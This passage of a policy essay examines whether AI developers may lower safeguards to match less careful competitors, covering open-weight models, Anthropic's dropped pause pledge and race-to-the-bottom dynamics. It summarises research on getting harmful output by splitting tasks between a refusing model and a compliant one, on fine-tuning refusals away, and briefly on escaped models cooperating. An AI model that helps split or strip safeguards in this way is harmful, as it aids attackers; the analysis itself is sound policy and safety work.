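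The case also supports the careful developer's third claim, though for a different reason. Removing safeguards that stop almost nobody adds little risk, whatever rivals do. A developer could respond by building better ones, but Uren doubts that this would help much with hacking, because legitimate security work and crime can look identical to anyone who doesn't know what the user intends.

How easily attackers can switch to a riskier model depends on who they are. The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one such model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It also reports that the nonprofit Mozilla lists a setup for running the model that uses 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

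An attacker can avoid most of that trouble by paying a company to run the model, which can be cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated attacks against company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the price of a long run at about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can watch for misuse and ban customers, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

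Attackers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, points out that a professional team can remove them and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Even so, switching to a riskier model is probably easier for an experienced hacker than for a novice in biology who has only used a popular chatbot. Biological safeguards are largely meant to stop novices, so the argument that lowering safeguards adds no risk may be weaker for biology than for hacking.

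### What attackers gain from combining models

Williams and colleagues think the last condition, that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, is unlikely to hold. They cite experiments from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which showed that a person can get harmful results from two models when neither would produce them alone. The attacker splits the task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses malicious requests and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't.

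In their first experiment, the researchers tried to obtain computer programs with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, for 300 tasks in total. They asked one of three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 to write a secure program, without mentioning the flaw. Then they had one of five weaker open-weight models edit the flaw into it. For comparison, they had each model attempt the whole task alone, both from a single prompt and in the same two steps.

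The largest gain came from combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The pair succeeded on 43 per cent of the tasks. Alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded on about 3 per cent and Claude 3 Opus on none, because Claude nearly always refused. The gain was smaller for Mixtral, which succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks alone and 31 per cent with help from Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers got similar results with images. They asked DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, for a picture of a person in an unrealistic setting, such as eating lunch in space, then used Stable Diffusion, a weaker model, to make the person nude. The two models together succeeded 30 per cent of the time, while neither exceeded 2 per cent alone.

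Another experiment covered 130 hacking tasks that were harder to split by hand. The weaker model generated three related but harmless tasks, Claude solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Mixtral alone and under 2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus alone.

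These experiments have limitations. Jones and colleagues used another model, GPT-4, to grade the programs and had Claude 3 Opus generate the tasks. They also did not try every known trick for getting round Claude's refusals, and a better one might have beaten the combination on some tasks. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent.

More importantly, the experiments pair a strong model that refuses with a weak one that complies, whereas the careful and lax developers in the opening case have equally capable models. The experiments therefore don't measure what happens when a developer removes safeguards from a second strong model. Equally capable models can still have different strengths. For example, one may be better at planning an experiment and the other at finding out why it failed. An attacker who already uses the lax model could benefit if the careful developer's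 model also began to answer dangerous questions. This is why risk rises in the last row of the table, even though every attacker already has an unguarded model.

Claude gave useful help without producing anything malicious, so a model's refusals protect less than they seem to when attackers can split up the task. Removing those refusals would therefore add less risk than testing each model alone would suggest. Jones and colleagues also found that success generally rose as either model in the pair became more capable. The careful developer's harmless-looking answers may therefore become more dangerous as the lax developer's model improves, even if the careful developer changes nothing. Refusals do little to prevent this, but controls on who may use the model for advanced biology could still help.

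### Accidents and loss of control

The second claim in the argument does not apply to accidents, because a person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot did not choose it for being the least safe. Williams and colleagues identify harms that are likely to increase with the number of people exposed, such as bad health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis" (a popular name for delusions that conversations with a chatbot appear to encourage).

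Suppose that the careful and lax developers each have 100 million users, and that a certain safeguard cuts the number of users who come to serious harm each year from 5 in a million to 1 in a million. If only the careful developer uses the safeguard, 100 of its users and 500 of the lax developer's users are harmed each year, a total of 600. If the careful developer removes the safeguard, it adds 400 cases and the total rises to 1,000, even though its rival's model was already the riskier one. The scale is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

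This objection matters more for a general promise of safety parity than for the competitor clauses now in force. OpenAI's clause, for example, does not authorize the company to relax its protections for users in a mental health crisis.

The clause does cover AI self-improvement, which brings in another danger: developers could lose control of a model. Suppose that each of two models, without adequate monitoring and containment, has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in this way. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

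1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

The second model almost doubles the risk. If the careful developer's safeguards had reduced its own model's risk to 0.1 per cent, the combined risk would have been about 1.1 per cent, so removing them would add nearly 0.9 percentage points. One model's escape would not prevent another's, so the lax developer's recklessness does not excuse the careful developer for removing its safeguards in this case.

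The risks are probably not independent, however. A footnote to the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* explains that developers use similar technology, so a flaw that makes one model dangerous may well affect the others. If each of two models has a 1 per cent risk of causing a disaster, and q is the chance that the second causes one given that the first does, the combined risk is 1% × (2 − q). It is 1.5 per cent when q is a half. When the two models always fail together, it is 1 per cent, so the second unguarded model adds no risk.

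Adding up the risks also overstates the total when each risk is large, because a second catastrophe matters less if the first has already killed everyone. Other effects could make the total risk higher than the sum. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. They add that more developers mean stronger competition, which may encourage each to take more risks.

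Nobody knows how these effects balance out. But a developer claiming that lowering safeguards adds almost no risk of losing control would have to show that its model would fail in almost exactly the same circumstances as its rival's. If OpenAI ever applied its clause to self-improvement, it would have great difficulty meeting its own condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

### Who counts as a competitor

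The opening case has only one lax developer, but real companies have to decide whose models to compare with their own, and their policies differ. OpenAI's clause concerns "another frontier AI model developer", while Anthropic's former clause covered any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem". Microsoft's comparison with open-weight models makes its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate, according to the review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

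The decision matters most for open-weight models, because their safeguards are easy to remove. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor everyone who uses the model, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also undo much of the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its hacking tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task until testers repeated the attempt a few times.

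The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given and none of the tasks in "dual-use" biology, which can be used for medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Such a model would score close to zero on safety, so if it counts as a competitor, parity leaves every developer of a comparable model with almost no safeguards.

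The no-added-risk argument depends on which models attackers can get, whether or not commercial rivals made them. A developer that leaves out open-weight models because it doesn't regard their makers as commercial rivals can still defend matching as a way to save money, but not by claiming that it adds no risk.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. In hacking, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The gap is smaller on general tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the engineer Sebastian Raschka's calculation that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was about three months behind.

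If a developer took a promise to match the least safe competitor literally, many of its safeguards would therefore last only a few months. It would introduce them when its model first crossed a capability threshold and remove them once an open-weight model caught up. By then it would usually have a newer model that was ahead of the open ones, and the first step of the argument would not apply to that model, so for the leading companies the argument mostly concerns older models. OpenAI's Astra, for example, reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September, and with a lag of 6 to 7 months, no open-weight model would match it yet.

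The delay is also valuable because, according to AISI, it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. This is a reason to keep strong safeguards on a new model even if an unguarded equivalent is certain to appear within the year. However, AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology.

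Some open-weight models deserve a score above zero. Z.AI first gave selected security experts access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable protections, because users cannot easily reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Users can still supply the missing information later, for example by letting the model search for it.

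### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI used reasoning of this kind in August 2025, when deciding whether to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the model. Because OpenAI could do little about misuse after the release, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to what people could already obtain.

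The team assumed that attackers would alter the model. They imagined a skilled group that could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on training it further, and then did that training themselves. They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They trained one version further on biology, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

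They then compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. It was significantly better than the others at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. But on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. In hacking, gpt-oss remained below o3 even with the extra training, and neither model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

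Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that the company did not rely on the comparison alone. Before the release, OpenAI first asked whether attackers could train the model to reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. OpenAI then asked whether the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. The company's competitor clause concerns safeguards for models at or above the High threshold, so OpenAI was not using it here. The harder case would be a model that had crossed the threshold when an equally dangerous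 one was already available.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to make this comparison. It could download its rivals' models and test them directly, and it hardly had to judge their safeguards, since attackers could remove those from any of the models. Even so, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests. OpenAI also did not give the rival models the extra training it gave gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them. This error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A developer comparing its model with a closed rival's would know much less.

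Halving the amount of biological material in some of the training data also had little visible effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, so a rival that announces such a measure may not have a much safer model as a result.

Wallace and colleagues describe their results as noisy. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could still bring open-weight models to the High or Critical level.

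## Whether holding back hands the lead to less careful developers

A careful developer could accept that dropping its safeguards would add to the danger and still see a reason to drop them. Building strict safeguards delays a developer, and pausing delays it longer. If its rivals don't wait, they reach the next generation of models first, and the companies that care least about safety then lead the field. On this view, a careful developer does more good near the front with somewhat weaker protections than it could from behind with excellent ones.

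The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build protections while others continued without any, the least protected companies would determine how fast the field moved. The more responsible ones could then no longer contribute safety research or do the public much good. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

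Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. With less money and fewer good researchers, the company would presumably fall further behind.

This argument can hold even when the no-added-risk argument fails. If the lax developer has not released its model, terrorists can't use it, so the careful developer's safeguards still prevent attacks and removing them would add risk. But if the lax developer is only a month behind and gaining, the careful one might still argue that slowing down would lose it the lead.

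### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It removed this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

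Anthropic dropped less than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that the company did not lower any existing protection. It gave up promises about future safeguards, which would have been far more demanding. For example, it no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

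In exchange, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals for its safety work, and publicly grades itself against them.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work if necessary in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first, already mentioned, is when all its competitors are demonstrably careful. The second is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. That promise lapses if Anthropic comes to believe that it has lost its significant lead. This limit is consistent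 with the argument about falling behind, since a developer with a comfortable lead can wait without losing it.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own reasons for the rewrite beyond the fear of falling behind competitors.

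One problem is what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". A promise to pause at a threshold works best if there is a recognisable moment when a model becomes dangerous, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough that others will believe the warning. Karnofsky no longer thinks there is such a moment. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

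A company that paused in the grey zone would bear all the disadvantages of stopping but couldn't convince anyone else to stop. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in that zone.

Karnofsky also thinks the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff knew that if they declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

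This argument is slightly awkward because it defends a looser rule on the grounds that the company might be tempted to cheat on the strict one. Anthropic could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental. Few organisations have the expertise, and many of those that do have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. That is a fair reason not to rely on outside reviewers yet, though it weakens as they gain experience.

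Karnofsky objects to promising a unilateral pause. He thinks pausing alone could be the right decision in some future circumstances, but that these depend on politics and the available evidence in ways he can't specify in advance.

### When a pause would backfire

Some invented figures show how much the argument has to establish. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does. A pause would give the careful developer time for safety work that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, whoever ends up leading. But it would also raise the probability that a careless developer leads, by an amount d. A careless lead is 10 points worse, so

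change in risk = 10 × d − 2

The pause increases the risk only if it makes a careless lead more than 20 percentage points more likely (d > 0.2).

If the chance that a careless developer leads is 40 per cent without the pause, the risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per cent. If the pause raises that chance to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 13 per cent and the pause was worthwhile. If it raises the chance to 70 per cent, the risk rises to 15 per cent and the developer should have kept going. At 60 per cent, the pause leaves the risk unchanged.

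In general, the break-even point is the reduction in risk from holding back divided by the difference in risk between having a careful developer in the lead and having a careless one. It varies greatly with the assumptions.

| Risk if a careful developer leads | Risk if a careless one leads | Cut in risk from the pause | The pause backfires if a careless lead becomes more likely by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
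| 10% | 20% | 2 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 50% | 2 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 100 points, which is impossible |
| 10% | 20% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

The calculation assumes that the safety work helps even if the careless developer takes the lead, which favours pausing. But rivals might ignore that work. With the same 40 per cent starting chance of a careless lead, if the pause lowers the risk from 10 to 8 per cent under a careful lead but does not change it under a careless one, the break-even point falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

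Nobody knows the real values. But a developer that refuses to pause because a pause would help its rivals has to argue that it would help them enough, and that they are dangerous enough, to outweigh the benefit of what the developer would do with the time.

### How much time safeguards cost

The safeguards in the opening case seem to have given competitors little advantage. Anthropic reports that it introduced its protections against biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". According to Karnofsky, the work involved building filters into the systems that serve customers, keeping their running costs low, handling complaints about harmless requests being blocked, and deciding which customers to exempt. It took effort from many teams, and he isn't sure it deserved all the attention it got, but Anthropic did not have to stop training models to do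 it.

The strongest safeguards, however, could require a long delay. Under Anthropic's old policy, people generally expected the company to protect its most capable future models against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. He sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much in some other way. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, currently impossible to achieve.

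Events since then give some idea of how far shorter delays set a developer back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that it was moving well over a hundred employees into safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

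According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Those companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of a lead of six months or more over a Chinese one.

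Anthropic has also given up time by holding back a finished model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still stayed in the leading group. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, and he thought the others would find it hard to catch up. Delaying a release is only partly comparable to pausing training, since a company can keep using a model that it has not released.

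Safeguards can also slow a developer indirectly, because a company has less money for computing power if its filters drive away customers. Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. But companies have to list such risks in a filing, so the warning doesn't indicate the size of the effect.

### Careful compared with whom

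The argument depends on the developer that holds back being more careful than the one that overtakes it. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he declines to name, would treat a pause as an opportunity. This is also why he doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

A delay of a few weeks would probably benefit other leading American companies first, and these are not obviously the careless ones. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI had already paused training of its Astra model for a little over two weeks. This is only weak evidence that these companies are careful, because voicing support is easy and the pause was short. But if Anthropic lost its place to a company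 only slightly less careful, the harm would be small. In the third row of the table, where a careless lead is only 2 points worse, the pause cannot backfire.

The argument that holding back hands the lead to less careful developers applies better to a pause of years than to one of weeks, because a longer pause could let in developers with weaker protections.

A developer's carefulness can also change. If it gives up safeguards to keep its lead, it becomes more like the rivals it hoped to keep out, and there is less reason for it to lead. Suppose that cutting corners raises the risk under its leadership from 10 to 15 per cent. A careless rival's lead is then only 5 points worse, so a pause that cuts the risk by 2 points increases the overall risk only if it makes that rival more than 40 percentage points more likely to lead.

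A developer may not need to be in front to have influence either. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it demonstrates good practices and pressures others to copy them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic has to attract good candidates for this to work, which is easier for a successful company, but it doesn't need to have the best model. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that a company can race to the top from second or joint first place.

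The same post contains a more serious objection, which is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build more powerful models itself. If this adds 1 point to the risk no matter who leads, and a pause would avoid it, then the benefit of pausing rises from 2 points to 3. The break-even point in the main example then moves from 20 points to 30.

A leading developer is in the best position to propose limits on all developers. Karnofsky compares it to the winning player in a game, whose offer of a draw is the most credible. Rivals are more likely to accept limits if they do not expect to win without them. This is a good reason for a careful developer to want the lead, but only if it is prepared to propose limits at some point.

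### Whether a pause could move governments

A pause might do more good than direct safety work if it persuaded governments to slow all developers down. The developer would give up a lot by pausing, which would make its warning believable. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic could have prompted action on the problem the company describes, and that it will not get the same reaction by reporting high risk while carrying on.

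Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate. He thinks that a company that stopped alone, without strong evidence of danger, would look "deluded and over-alarmist". This would encourage other developers, who might find it easier to raise money and recruit. The company would also have less credibility when it later did have strong evidence.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay gives his view some support. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. But Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown. Governments have not yet had to respond to a leading company that stopped for a long time to its own obvious disadvantage, so the reaction to the essay is only weak evidence of how they would respond to such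 a pause.

The forum post *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could shift dramatically once AI begins to transform the world, and that efforts on the scale required have many precedents. If so, a developer may do better to wait to pause until people are ready to listen, which fits Karnofsky's preference for keeping the option open. But a company that hasn't committed to pausing may always decide that it is too early.

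Karnofsky also predicted in February that a policy like Anthropic's would not lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Around the same time, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay without a matching promise from its rivals. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction, because Anthropic was not following a pause rule. But it is now harder to defend the broader claim that no company can slow down alone, at least for delays of this length.

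Hours after that announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. UA.News does not report any matching delay by OpenAI. Amodei believes only a law would secure widespread compliance, and he wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

### A convenient conclusion

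The argument that holding back would hand the lead to less careful developers leads a company to do what its investors would want anyway. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. It would have been unusual to offer those investors a commitment that might one day have required the company to stop training models.

Any developer can also use the argument if it believes it is more careful than a competitor that might overtake it, and most companies can find such a competitor. If they all reason this way, none of them slows down, including those that are wrong about being more careful. Fear of falling behind can itself cause the harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

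The argument may still be true, since people with an interest in a conclusion are sometimes right. Williams and Freund, who do not speak for Anthropic, largely agree with its justification and consider the collective problem real. But outsiders should ask for more evidence than the company's word, and they can check whether it also accepts the argument's inconvenient implications. If Anthropic can't be safe enough alone, it should want rules that bind everyone, including itself. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought its lobbying fell short of what its argument implied. Amodei's legislative proposals since then have narrowed that gap, although critics of regulation suspect that large companies favour rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow.

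The six-week delay is hard to use as evidence either way. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out three weeks before the announcement. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the training date, because the company's share filing had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

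### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics object more to how Anthropic had described its old policy than to the new one. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, the forum user Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He wrote that some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed hackers. He had warned them that this was impossible and that the company would eventually change the standard, but they had dismissed the warning.

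thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and so made it harder for other companies and governments to trust it. He also gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, since it was not going to keep the promises anyway.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had explicitly reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR had suggested a similar exception when it first described such policies in 2023. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

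The policy's text partly supports both sides. Anthropic put the promise to pause in the opening summary and the exception in a footnote, so only readers who found the footnote would have known not to count on a pause. If employees then described the promise as firm, as Habryka reports, the critics have the better case about what people could reasonably believe.

Anthropic wants developers to adopt strong safeguards together, and its remaining promises about competitors depend on companies being able to believe each other. A company that drops one commitment because its rivals are racing makes its next commitment less believable, which makes joint adoption harder to achieve. Karnofsky answers that a promise Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was worth little, and that dropping it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal.

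Williams and Freund take a position in between. They first reacted rather negatively, because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive on closer reading. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the open change, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

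They still worry that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work, and that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing anything comparable in return. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that other companies had weakened their pause pledges. This is consistent with that second worry, but it doesn't establish that those companies were following Anthropic.

### Staying competitive without matching

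Even if every premise holds, the argument only supports giving up safeguards that harm a developer's competitive position more than they improve safety. Karnofsky's own standard is similar, since he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A safeguard that puts little burden on the business does well by that standard, whatever the lax developer is doing.

In the original figures, a careless lead carries 10 points more risk than a careful one. Suppose that filters on dangerous biology questions cut the risk by 0.5 points but annoy some customers, which makes a careless lead 1 point more likely. That adds 0.1 points of risk, so the filters still reduce it by 0.4 points overall. Suppose also that protection against state-backed hackers would cut the risk by 3 points but require a two-year pause that made a careless lead 50 points more likely. The pause would add 5 points of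 risk, for a net increase of 2 points. On these numbers, the careful developer should keep the filters but should not pause alone for the stronger security.

A promise to match the least safe competitor would lead to a different decision. If the lax developer has no filters, the careful one would have to remove its own, even though they barely slow it down. Parity depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are, while the argument about falling behind also depends on how close the rival is and how much time each safeguard takes. A reckless developer two years behind would give the careful one almost no reason to hurry, but under parity it would still set the standard for everyone once its model crossed the same capability threshold.

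Anthropic's own decisions follow this distinction fairly closely. It withdrew its promise to pause for safeguards it thought it could not build alone, but kept its protections against known biological weapons, which it had already shown it could maintain. The careful developer in the opening case is asking about the second kind of protection, so it could accept everything Anthropic says about falling behind and still have no reason to remove its protections.

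## How matching can lower safety across an industry

A careful developer that drops its safeguards becomes a less safe competitor, which gives any rival that has promised safety parity a reason to lower its own safeguards. If this reaction spreads, it becomes a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety because others have done so or because it expects them to.

### Four developers and a repeated mistake

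Suppose four developers have equally capable models and score 9, 8, 6 and 3 for safety. Each has promised to match its least safe rival, and they all adjust at the same time. The first three drop to 3, while the fourth rises to 6, the lowest score among its rivals. In the next round the fourth drops back to match the others, leaving all four at 3. They would all end at 6 if the fourth developer moved first and the others waited, but the company with the weakest safeguards seems unlikely to go first.

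If developers knew exactly how safe their rivals were, matching would stop at a safety level of 3, because nobody has a rival below that. But they have to estimate it. Suppose all four underestimate their rivals by one point and match their estimates. They mistake 3 for 2 and drop to 2, then mistake 2 for 1 and drop to 1. After a third round they are all at 0, which means they have no safeguards.

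A promise to stay one point above the least safe rival is more stable. A developer that rates this rival at 2 when its true level is 3 adds a point and stays at 3. If it underrates the rival by two points, it sets its own level at 2, and safety levels start to fall again. In general, the level changes each round by the promised margin minus the amount by which developers underrate their rivals.

| Round | Exact matching, no error | Exact matching, rivals underrated by 1 | One point above, rivals underrated by 1 | One point above, rivals underrated by 2 |
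|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If developers match each other exactly, one biased developer is enough to start a decline in safety. It drops to 2 by mistake and the others then correctly match it, so the level falls by one point every two rounds instead of every round. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can bias companies in this direction.

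Honest errors in judging rivals' safety also tend to lower a developer's standards, because a developer that follows the rule acts on its lowest reading. Suppose it has three rivals at safety level 3, and each reading is equally likely to be a point too low, correct or a point too high, independently of the others. The developer drops to 2 if at least one reading is too low, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. It rises to 4 only if all three readings are too high, which has a probability of about 4 per cent.

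OpenAI's clause includes such a margin. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) attributes a similar promise to Anthropic's former clause, quoting the words "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". Those words do not appear in the passage that Williams and colleagues reproduce. Real safeguards aren't scored out of ten, so it is hard to tell whether a company's margin is larger than its likely error.

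### Sudden collapse and risk creep

One careless developer causes the sudden fall from 9 to 3. Williams and colleagues think a collapse like this is possible in the AI industry because competition is so intense, unless a government or regulator can step in.

Safety can also decline without such a defector. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the compounding of small increases in risk from many models, none of them enough to cross a threshold. Suppose that developers regard a 5 per cent rise in total risk as too small to matter, and measure each rise from the current level. If four developers each cause one such rise every three months, the risk more than doubles after 16 rises in a year (1.05¹⁶ ≈ 2.18), even though nobody has misjudged a rival or broken a promise. If they had instead agreed to keep total risk within 10 per cent of its original level, the second rise would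 have exceeded the limit (1.05² = 1.1025).

A collapse is easy to notice, and Williams and colleagues suggest that it could damage public trust and provoke a backlash against the industry. They add that a company may be more exposed to lawsuits if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. With risk creep, outsiders have no obvious moment to object, although researchers or journalists may spot the trend, particularly after an incident.

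If an irresponsible developer shifts the baseline for the whole industry by releasing a risky model, later small increases in risk start from a higher level.

### Matching as a deterrent

In the example, the developers discover each other's safety levels and then react. But a rival that knows in advance that the others will match any cut to its safeguards may decide not to make one. This is the best argument for promising to match, and it holds whether or not a second unguarded model adds risk.

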